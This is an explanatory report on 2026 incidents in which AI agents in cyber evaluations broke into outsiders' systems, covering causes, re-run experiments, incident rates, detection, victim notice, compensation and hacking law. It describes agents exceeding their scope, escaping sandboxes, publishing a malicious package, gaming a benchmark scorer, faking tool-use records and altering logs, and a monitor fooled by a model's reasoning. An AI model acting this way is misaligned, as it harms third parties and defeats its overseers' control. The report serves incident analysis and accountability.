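The AI Village agents wrote to strangers because Sage had given them goals that involved strangers. Nobody had asked the agents in the security tests to involve outsiders, so their actions need more explanation. AISI says its agents were trying to complete their assigned task. That is probably true of nearly all the 2026 cases, but most agents given the same task never targeted an outsider.

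Investigators have suggested that agents act against outsiders because of blocked tasks, unclear limits, a belief that everything was simulated, missing safeguards, and training that rewards results regardless of method. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

### Blocked tasks with no way out

In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the agent had lost its target or failed to make progress against it before attacking a real system. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions on the correct system without finding the flag. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 cut off its own access to its target by giving the target the same network address as another machine. The model tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the command from working, and the model tried to give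 up seven more times. The exception was Claude Mythos 5, which settled on its PyPI plan within 70 actions.

Anthropic tested whether giving the research model a way to end the task would have helped. It re-ran the model from points in the original transcript, with added instructions that it could stop without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. The model quit within four turns in every re-run that started when the target went down, and within ten turns in 40 percent of those that started at its later debate about whether the internet was real. This is good evidence that the lack of this option mattered, because only the instructions had changed, though it comes from one model and one transcript.

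AISI also thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking. In some of its runs, the wrong prompt misled the agent into believing it could not solve the task within the rules. The error explains only part of the behaviour, since agents with the right prompt overstepped too. AISI's incident report doesn't compare how often agents overstepped with and without the error, so it doesn't show how much difference the error made.

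Much smaller obstacles can have a similar effect. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary computer tasks and simulated faults such as a missing file or a web page that would not load. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65 percent), the agent did something the researchers rated as medium or high risk, and in half of those cases it did not tell the user. The 65 percent also includes snooping around the user's own computer, so it does not measure how often agents harmed outsiders. When a page was missing, agents running in one popular framework contacted a third party without being asked in 65 of 120 runs. The email tool was simulated, so nobody received anything.

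Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes agents that turned to hacking after "access denied" errors, although their prompts contained nothing about security. Some prompts did include encouragement such as "this task is urgent".

Public records show the same sequence outside the laboratory. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe three cases from May and June in which agents probed data providers after an ordinary request failed. In one, an agent tried to attack an Australian government health agency's website minutes after a security service blocked a download. It then got the same file, which was public, from a less protected server. Cable and colleagues, who found these cases, link two of the three to OpenAI's agents on circumstantial evidence from their targets, methods and timing.

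### The disputed motive for attacking Hugging Face

Blocked tasks also led to the attack on Hugging Face. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that 198 of the 898 tasks in the ExploitGym benchmark had never been solved by any model, and that 93 percent of the discussion on the agents' message board concerned those 198. Investigators disagree about what the agents were trying to gain.

Wijk and colleagues found from the agents' reasoning that the agents went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the benchmark's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Hugging Face's investigators had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. But within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could already produce the right answer to any task. They believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent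 that had not used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI likewise reports that most of the agents already had the correct flag, and that the check they feared did not exist.

Wijk and colleagues' account is more convincing because they read the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to work from traces on its own servers. Their account also implies that hiding the solutions better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

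More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing joined in, although they recognised that it was out of scope and unethical. Confusion about the rules therefore explains little of their behaviour. They thought the research would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

### Unclear limits and assumed permission

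None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope. The effect of this omission is clearest with Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. When questioned partway through, the model said in 89 percent of its answers that the company was real and in 75 percent that it had permission. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, the model answered every time that it had none.

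Anthropic then re-ran parts of the attack with one piece of evidence changed. With the original evidence, the model interacted with the real site in about 69 percent of re-runs. Adding a registration record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67 percent). A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those re-runs the model only read data. A direct note from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. So Opus 4.7 was already treating the company as real, but had seen no sign that it was off limits.

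Mythos 5 responded to a reminder too, but the effect wore off quickly. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of re-runs when the message came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns came in between. The effect of a rule at the top of a prompt might have faded long before the end of a run with more than a thousand actions.

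AISI's agents had no rules for using the internet either. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what they did "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish literally and ignores what the person meant.

The comparison fits Opus 4.7 better than some other models. In separate work on out-of-scope actions in its cyber tests, AISI found that every model it checked had tried to cheat. Clear limits help, but some models will cross a limit they have just acknowledged. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out.

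### The belief that everything was simulated

Mistaking the internet for a simulation can explain only half of Anthropic's incidents. Mythos 5 and the research model wrote that the internet they had reached was a simulation, but Opus 4.7 identified its target as real. The early Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated and mostly treated any machine it found as part of the exercise.

Even for Mythos 5, the belief influenced the model's actions less than one might expect. Anthropic re-ran the model from the point just before it committed to publishing its package, and added evidence that the systems were real. The share of re-runs in which the model acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45 percent. If a sincere mistake had caused the attack, such a large change in what the model wrote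 should have come with a change in its actions.

A flat statement that it had reached "a live host on the public internet" stopped the model from publishing by its original route, although in 22 percent of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Believing the host was live therefore had some effect, but the model needed to be nearly certain before it would stop. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm (27 percent against 13 percent) when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read.

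In the original run, the research model stopped after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic re-ran the test from that point, the model stopped within ten actions 5.5 percent of the time. It never stopped when a fictional company's name replaced the real one, so the real name had a small effect.

AISI's evidence is mixed on whether the agents thought they were still inside the test. They referred at one point to "real GitHub", according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), but SC Media reports that at other points they seemed to think they were still in the test. An agent can hold both views if it accepts that a website is real but decides that the people on it are not. When Anthropic later recreated the situation, Mythos 5 wrote in about a quarter of its harmful runs that the infrastructure was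 real but the people were bots or actors.

### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to a "harness and operational failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools.) In September, it named two alignment problems: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on, and recklessness, which means persisting with a task even when this could cause harm. The explanation changed mainly because of the re-runs. Mythos 5 carried on after acknowledging that its targets might be real, and Opus 4.7 had acted without needing to believe it was in a simulation.

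Anthropic's September diagnosis is more credible than its July one, partly because it is less flattering to the company. In July, Anthropic put most of the blame on a faulty set-up at a contractor, but in September it also blamed models it had trained. The two diagnoses are compatible, because the open connection let the agents reach strangers and the alignment problems explain how they then behaved. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented every incident.

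Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that the explanation changed, but nobody ever doubted which model had acted. They treat "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" as names for patterns of behaviour, a useful caution because naming a pattern doesn't explain its cause.

### Anthropic's recreated scenario

Re-running a transcript from the middle shows how a model continues what it, or another model, has already started. To see what models do from the start, Anthropic simulated the situation. An automated auditor gave each model a capture-the-flag task on a realistic but fake internet. The task had no solution inside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, the rate of severe harm was 82 percent for Mythos 5, 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent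 for Claude Mythos 5.1.

A second set of tasks, in ordinary software and data work, could be completed only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking task | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
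| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that the newest models do much better than Mythos 5. They do, but in the hacking task Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The improvement in that column is mostly a recovery from one unusually bad model. Sandbox escapes show a more convincing decline. (Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model there too, but its own chart puts Sonnet 4.6 higher.)

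The percentages are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur in a normal test, because the auditor actively tries to provoke it. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. This is less worrying than a model persuading itself that a real environment is fake. But Mythos 5 made that mistake on the real internet, so it is dangerous for a model to act less carefully when it believes it is in a simulation.

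### Training and missing safeguards

Anthropic could not find a single cause in its training. It looked at reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for success. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2 to 4 percent of attempts and did not become more common during training, which suggests that the rewards did not consistently encourage it.

A rarer but seemingly more relevant pattern appeared in about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's training attempts, in which the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These cases were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The model was in a simulation each time, but Anthropic suspects that so much practice in artificial settings may lead models to assume a simulation whenever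 they are unsure.

Anthropic also trained two versions of Mythos 5 and now regrets its choice of which to release. It trained one partly on tasks made deliberately impossible, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. It released the other because employees found it more usable and its test results were only slightly worse. In a later experiment, Anthropic trained a half-finished copy of the model on a wider range of impossible tasks. The copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Another model did the scoring, on only 12 scenarios, but the gap is large enough to suggest that leaving out the impossible tasks contributed to the released model's biased reasoning.

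The best experimental evidence about training's role in the Hugging Face attack is indirect. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored, which is known as reward hacking. The variant attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did. This shows that such training can produce this kind of attack. It is less certain that training did so at OpenAI, although Lemieux and Abouzeid report that probing increased, and was rewarded, during a training run used to produce the model mainly responsible.

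The effect of missing safeguards is easier to assess. Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each of its three main incidents, and a single flag can end a session. A separate filter for coding agents would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI measured a hundredfold reduction with its product set-up, though that set-up differs in several ways at once.

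These results show that the filters would have interrupted most of the attacks. They don't explain why the agents chose to attack, since the testers had also switched the filters off in the uneventful runs.

### A criminologist's view

Lemieux and Abouzeid compared 18 documented incidents with 11 families of criminological theory to see which describe the agents' behaviour without assuming human feelings. They start from Robert Merton's 1938 idea that people who are pressed towards a goal but denied legitimate means will "innovate" with means of their own. Later theorists added that illegitimate means must also be within reach. In the 2026 cases, the means within reach were leaked passwords, an email provider that PyPI had not blocked, and a package store that agents could write to.

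Routine activity theory, which explains crime by opportunity, is a closer match for these incidents. Under this theory, crime depends on whether anyone is able to restrain the offender, guard the target or control the place. At OpenAI, no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, and the package store gave them a route to the internet. Hugging Face's security system detected the attack but rated it too low to alert the staff on duty. At AISI, a student and a maintainer successfully guarded the targets.

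Theories of crime that rely on emotion or social bonds apply poorly to AI agents. Self-control theory, which links crime to impulsiveness, is an especially poor description of agents that pursued one goal for 10 to 34 hours.

The theories of opportunity have an advantage in this comparison because they require no claim about motive, where the evidence is weakest. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that technical explanations such as reward hacking often fit the same facts equally well, and they present their results as a test of plausibility, not as proof of causes. Their approach is mainly useful because it directs attention to people and organisations that could have interrupted an attack, including some that had nothing to do with the model's training.

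### How often it happens

The published figures range from more than half of all runs to almost none, because they count different things.

| Runs | What counts | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 | Same | 9 of 43 | 20.9% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| Anthropic, first review | Unauthorised access to a real system | 6 of 141,006 | 0.004% |
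| Jha and colleagues | Risky behaviour after a simulated fault | 1,297 of 2,000 | 65% |

Testers rarely run a task only once, so a per-run incident rate can understate the danger to outsiders. If each run has a probability *p* of an incident and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one incident in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over ten runs, this is 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or about 90 percent, for Mythos 5 and about 25 percent for Sol.

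Both results are rough. With only 43 runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for Mythos 5's incident rate is about 11 to 35 percent per run, which puts the chance of at least one incident in ten runs between about 70 and 99 percent. The five other models AISI tested had no incidents, but that is weaker evidence than it looks. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model as prone to overstepping as Mythos 5 would get through nine runs without an incident about 12 percent of the time.

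The runs were not independent either, because some agents reused GitHub accounts that earlier agents had left behind, and some runs shared the same wrong prompt. Shared causes like these make incidents cluster. Suppose half of all batches contain an error that gives each run a 42 percent chance of an incident, and the other half are safe. The average is still 21 percent per run, but the chance of at least one incident in a batch of ten falls from 90 to about 50 percent. But a batch that has one incident will probably have several, as AISI's did.

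Pooling the figures would be misleading. Adding AISI's runs to those in Anthropic's first review gives 16 incidents in 141,128 runs, or about 0.01 percent. Most of those runs are Anthropic's, so the pooled rate hides that one model overstepped in a fifth of its runs under particular conditions. AISI's count includes failed attempts, while Anthropic's covers break-ins. The models, tasks and prompts also differed, and AISI's agents had internet access from the start, whereas Anthropic's first had to discover it.

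Anthropic's incident rate depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Its first review found six incidents in 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, or about 1 in 23,500. After finding the January case, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further incidents as serious. With the January case, the total is seven, or about 1 in 69 million transcripts. This rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because the second search included a huge number of transcripts in which Claude had no chance of reaching an outsider.

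### What the incident record leaves out

Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the organisations whose tests caused them. An incident becomes publicly known only if somebody notices it and decides to publish it. Lemieux and Abouzeid borrow criminology's term "dark figure" for the cases that go unnoticed or unpublished. OpenAI's monitors, for example, covered only 20 percent of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases. OpenAI warns that its reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs".

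The true number of incidents is therefore almost certainly higher than the published one. The effect on rates is harder to predict, because uneventful runs usually go unpublished too. AISI's report is unusual in giving the total number of runs for a test that went wrong. Cable and colleagues avoided relying on what developers chose to publish by searching the public records of a website-scanning service, but those records can't show how many agents met a blocked page and gave up.

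Selection also weakens conclusions about causes. Blocked tasks appear in most of the known incidents, but they may be just as common in tests where nothing happened. Anthropic's re-runs are valuable because they change one condition at a time, which isn't possible with a collection of past incidents.

Public incident databases offer little help in explaining why agents act against outsiders. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. For the 2026 cases, the public can read the full reasoning only where a developer has released it, as Anthropic did for the PyPI run.

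## Detection, notice, clean-up and compensation

AISI took up to three days to notice the damage from its tests, and Anthropic took about seven months in its January case. The testers then had to stop their tests, find and tell the victims, remove what the agents had left behind, and decide whether to compensate the victims for any losses. They have published a fair amount about every step except compensation.

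| Case | First harmful act | Detection | Notice to victims | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's agents on GitHub | From 25 July | Demir, during the attack; AISI's security team, 28 July | By 4 August | AISI, 4 August |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July, but Anthropic reached only two of three organisations | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic, August | By 9 September | Anthropic, 9 September |
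| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 19–20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |

### How the harm came to light

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious pull request. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. It also suspended access to four models across the institute, according to SC Media, although it later traced unsanctioned actions to only two of them.

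The one-hour response was fast, but it is measured from the alert, which came up to three days after the first harmful act. The alert also depended on luck, because the agent happened to be using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. An agent that had no need to disguise its traffic might have carried on for longer. Demir, the student who warned myNetwork's maintainer, had probably found the attack before AISI did. The agent had time to answer him, rewrite its code and bring in a false reviewer before AISI ended the run.

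OpenAI had several chances to act before its agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about an agent scanning the internal network. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff traced this to the ExploitGym evaluation but advised that the run did not need to stop. After the agents' traffic brought down the package store on 4 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They closed the gaps they knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

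Most of these signs concerned OpenAI's own systems, so the staff who saw them may not have expected an attack on another company. But unauthorised internet access in May was a direct warning that agents could reach outsiders. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

Some of OpenAI's agents tried to avoid detection. In a letter to the company's chief executive, US congressman Casar (2026) points out that investigators found agents faking records of their tool use and trying to alter logs. None of the agents alerted a human. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence in its four cases, but some went unnoticed for months because nobody was reading the transcripts closely enough.

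Anthropic began its review on 23 July, only after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three cases, the earliest from April. Since the review found them so quickly, Anthropic could probably have found the April case much sooner.

That first scan still missed the January case. The wider scan first searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million (about 2 percent) for Claude to review. It found all four known cases again, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many unknown cases it would miss. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the PyPI run, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

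In another case, an outside group called the Nightingale Collective reported on 4 September that it had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a little-known German wiki. The agents had used the site to share answers during a web research task and to find ways round their restrictions. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

### Telling the victims

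Hugging Face could not ask OpenAI for help at first because it did not know whose agents had attacked it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

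The two companies made the connection three days later. An alert on 19 July had led OpenAI's staff to the account at Organization 1, the unnamed company where agents had stored stolen material. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the same account and the address of OpenAI's package server.

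Hugging Face spent the nine days after the break-in dealing with an unknown attacker. Its chief executive, Delangue, then said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. It was not clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Other people could only be notified through an intermediary. OpenAI reported in July that its agents had used leaked credentials for four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more in other evaluations. It promised to notify the services' owners, who then had to tell the people whose credentials had leaked. Those people may have had the most urgent reason to know. AISI also notified users its agents had interacted with through GitHub, but it contacted Demir and the maintainer directly as well.

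In July, Anthropic wrote that it had notified all three organisations, but added that it had reached only two and was still trying to contact the third. In September, it wrote that it had notified all affected parties, now including those in the January case. Since Anthropic had earlier counted an organisation as notified before it responded, the third organisation may have replied by September, or Anthropic may only have sent it more messages.

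The people whose data an agent read may not hear about it even if the organisation is told. In the January case, the model read the personal information of one person connected with the victim. Anthropic has not said whether anyone told that person, or the people in the database that Opus 4.7 reached.

### Removing what the agents left behind

AISI and GitHub needed to clean up quickly because agents in later runs had already reused one abandoned account. A similar problem occurred on OpenAI's own servers on 19 July, when agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access.

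However, deleting everything immediately can destroy evidence. OpenAI preserved the files in the Organization 1 account before removing them, and credentials in those copies led it to Hugging Face. On its own systems, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. It also reported the flaws in the package store to JFrog, which makes the software, and helped test the repairs, which also protect JFrog's other customers.

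Anthropic gave PyPI's team technical details of the malicious package and said it was working to repair the damage with the two organisations it had reached. It has not described the repairs, but the January case shows what they can involve. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model found a password in a file, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and changed the system's settings to make it easier to get in. Unless the owner noticed, the system could have stayed weakened for about seven months.

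Copied data is harder to clean up than a changed setting. Hugging Face could replace a stolen password, but nobody can recall a file that a stranger may have downloaded from a public dataset. Casar asked OpenAI which of the credentials and data its agents took it had kept, and where the rest had gone. He wrote on 2 September that the company's reply did not answer this, and gave it until 15 September to respond in full.

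### METR's reviews

All three testers asked METR for an outside review, but the reviews have progressed at different speeds. Wijk and colleagues published the OpenAI review on 26 August. Casar objected that it covered only 26 June to 13 July. The reviewers therefore could not examine the message boards in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

By 9 September, METR had signed an agreement to review the Anthropic incidents, including the January case. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information with it. These terms are broader than those at OpenAI, where the reviewers had six days on site.

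AISI's review was much less advanced when AISI last described it, in August. AISI said it intended to work with METR and that the two were still settling the scope. No findings from either Anthropic's review or AISI's had been published at the time of those statements.

METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search training data, and accepts that a full investigation could take months. Such an investigation would help explain why the agents acted as they did, but it would not measure what their victims lost. That would require asking the victims, which none of the published terms mentions.

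### What victims received

There is no public record of payment to any victim of the AISI, Anthropic or Hugging Face incidents. The testers may have paid some victims privately, but their public statements describe only practical help.

| Affected party | Help or benefit on record | Payment on record |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Joint investigation, access to OpenAI's cyber models, public thanks | None |
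| Demir and myNetwork's maintainer | Contact from AISI | None |
| GitHub | Joint clean-up with AISI | None |
| Organisations in Anthropic's cases | Notice; help with repairs for at least two | None |
| Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI | Technical details of the package | None |

The access to OpenAI's models is the only benefit in kind on record. It was useful to Hugging Face, whose investigators had found that commercial models' safety filters blocked their work. But OpenAI provided it through an existing programme and, in the same announcement, encouraged other defenders to apply, so a company with no losses could also have received it.

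Delangue's requests for the agents' records and $100 million worth of computing power went much further. He wrote on 25 July that he had made them at a meeting with OpenAI's executives, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. TechSpot notes that he did not want cash. In late July, The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not publicly committed to either request. Casar's letter shows that OpenAI had still not released the records by September.

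The Next Web suggests that what OpenAI owes depends on the cause. If the agents escaped by themselves, the industry has a new problem and needs new tools, but if an engineer set up the sandbox badly, OpenAI "owes an apology rather than a fund". This is a reasonable objection to OpenAI paying for the whole industry's defences, but a weak one to it repaying Hugging Face, whose costs were the same either way. An ordinary mistake by OpenAI would, if anything, make its responsibility for those costs clearer.

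In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security products, training and support for people who protect essential services. OpenAI did not present this as compensation for the attack.

Testers have been willing to spend money on investigating incidents. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for OpenAI's own investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The investigation also helped Hugging Face by establishing who had attacked the company and how, but it did not cover the cost of the hours Hugging Face's staff had worked.

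The thanks on record are also uneven. OpenAI and Delangue thanked each other in OpenAI's announcement. Hugging Face, the victim, apologised to its users for any disruption. Anthropic thanked Irregular, whose test had gone wrong, for helping to resolve the incidents, but its July report contains no thanks or apology to the organisations that Claude broke into. AISI credited human vigilance with preventing worse outcomes but did not name anyone or mention a reward.

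### What two people's time might be worth

The losses of the two people who stopped the myNetwork attack were probably small in money terms. All the hours in the table are invented for illustration, because neither person has published a record of them. The table uses the $60 an hour assumed earlier for reviewing agents' messages.

| Person | Assumed work | Hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Reviewing the changing pull request (4 hours), checking the second project (3), dealing with fraudulent emails and securing accounts (3) | 10 | $600 |
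| Reporter | Reading and testing the code (5 hours), answering the two false accounts (2), investigating the hidden instructions (1) | 8 | $480 |
| Both | | 18 | $1,080 |

If both the hours and the rate were three times as high, the total would still be under $10,000. The cost for each of the 122 runs in AISI's evaluation would be between about $9 and $80, so cost is a weak reason for not paying them.

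An hourly rate also leaves out the risk to Demir's reputation and the value of his warning to myNetwork's users. A bounty, a fixed reward for finding a problem, could account for both. Nobody can calculate that value precisely, but a tester could set an amount in advance.

### Ways to make good the losses

Direct repayment is the simplest option when the tester knows the victim and the victim has kept records. Hugging Face could add up its forensic specialists' fees and its staff's overtime and send OpenAI the bill. The two companies would find it harder to agree on payment for work that Hugging Face might have needed to do anyway, such as improving its alerts. A tester may also worry that paying amounts to admitting legal fault, though the two sides could agree in writing that it does not.

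Repayment works badly when losses are small and spread over many people. If 100,000 Hugging Face users each spent five minutes replacing their access tokens, they would lose more than 8,000 hours in total, worth $500,000 at $60 an hour, but each person would be owed only $5. Handling the claims could easily cost more than the payments. A donation to open-source projects or a free service for all users would be more practical, even if some of the benefit went to people who had lost nothing.

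Some victims don't know that a test harmed them, and others can't tell which tester was responsible. A standing fund could help. Testers would pay into it before each evaluation, and victims would claim from it instead of from a particular company. This would also avoid some disputes over shared blame. For example, when GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub account that Mythos 5 had created in AISI's test, three organisations had some connection with the harm. But someone would still have to confirm that a test agent caused the harm, which a victim usually can't do without the tester's records.

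Contributions can be small if they only need to cover ordinary cases. Anthropic's first review found three affected organisations in 141,006 runs. If each had lost $50,000, an invented figure, a charge of about $1 a run would have covered the losses. A single loss of $10 million over the same number of runs would require a charge of about $71 a run. One attack on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in could therefore empty a fund built for smaller cases.

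Insurance suits rare, expensive losses better, because an insurer can spread them over many customers and years. But it is hard to price, because insurers have only a handful of cases to work from and most testers have not published how many runs they carry out. Losses can also arrive together, since one contractor's mistake affected tests for several developers in 2026. Insurance pays only for harm that somebody discovers, so it would not have helped the victims in Anthropic's January case until August.

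Volunteers need a way to be compensated without submitting invoices. A tester could pay a fixed amount to anyone who correctly reports one of its agents, and a similar amount to any maintainer the agent targeted. Rewards can attract false reports, but the extra work of checking them would fall on the tester, which could compare each report with its own logs.

A company may prefer a confidential payment to public knowledge that an AI agent broke in through a weak password. But if both sides keep the payment secret, outsiders can't tell whether the tester paid fairly or paid at all. An independent reviewer with access to the records could publish the number of victims, how many had received an offer and the total paid, without naming the victims.

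## Legal liability and reporting duties

Testers have so far decided for themselves what to offer the people their agents harmed. A victim who wants more has to rely on laws written for human hackers and ordinary accidents. The US law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a person who knowingly used an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would be committing a crime, but that the legal question is more complex when an AI agent does it. A court can't imprison an agent or order it to pay damages, so responsibility could fall on the developer, the contractor or a government tester, or in some cases on nobody.

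### The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal hacking law. Its most relevant offences each require both an act and a state of mind.

| Offence | Act | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1030(a)(2) | Entering a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intent to enter |
| Section 1030(a)(4) | Entering a computer to commit fraud | Knowledge, and intent to defraud |
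| Section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sending code that causes damage | Knowledge of sending it, and intent to cause damage |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Entering a computer and causing damage | Intent to enter, and recklessness about the damage |

In the 2026 cases, agents entered systems without permission, took information and ran harmful code. These acts are easy to establish, but the state of mind required for liability is much harder to prove, because the people who started the tests did not choose the victims and mostly did not know they existed.

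*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a note by the law firm Ballard Spahr, suggests using section 1030(a)(5)(B). It argues that a company may be reckless if it disables a capable model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to outside networks. This is close to what OpenAI and AISI did. But under that section, recklessness applies only to the damage. A prosecutor would still have to prove that someone intentionally entered the victim's computer, and leaving an agent able to do so is not the same as intending it.

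The two precedents they cite don't solve this problem, because in both cases a person meant to reach the machines. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. He had written the program to enter other people's machines, even if he had not planned the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a carmaker had deliberately sent a software update to its customers' cars. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

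According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), an appeals court found in August that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim against Perplexity, whose AI agent acts for customers on Amazon's website. The court reasoned that the user had accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not. Ropes & Gray's *Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means for Agentic AI* (2026) adds that it may matter whether the user's device or the AI itself contacts the other company's server.

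By this reasoning, attention in a test shifts from the company that trained the model to whoever set the task and ran the machines, which would be AISI in its own test and probably Irregular in the tests it built. The comparison is imperfect because Perplexity's users had sent the agent to Amazon, whereas nobody had sent Claude to a security company's database.

Victims can also bring civil claims under the CFAA. The act counts the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in as a loss, and losses must usually total at least $5,000 in a year. But victims would still have to prove the violation, including intent, and the act rules out civil claims for negligently designed software.

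In June, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order makes prosecutions more likely but doesn't change what prosecutors must prove. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they lowered each safeguard, what containment they relied on and who approved the decision. Such a record would help a careful tester, but if the testing was careless, it could also prove that the tester knew the risk.

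### The UK Computer Misuse Act

Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to do something with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. The intent need not concern any particular computer, so a tester cannot defend itself by showing that nobody chose the victim. The better defence is that the tester meant its agents to enter only simulated systems, which it was authorised to enter.

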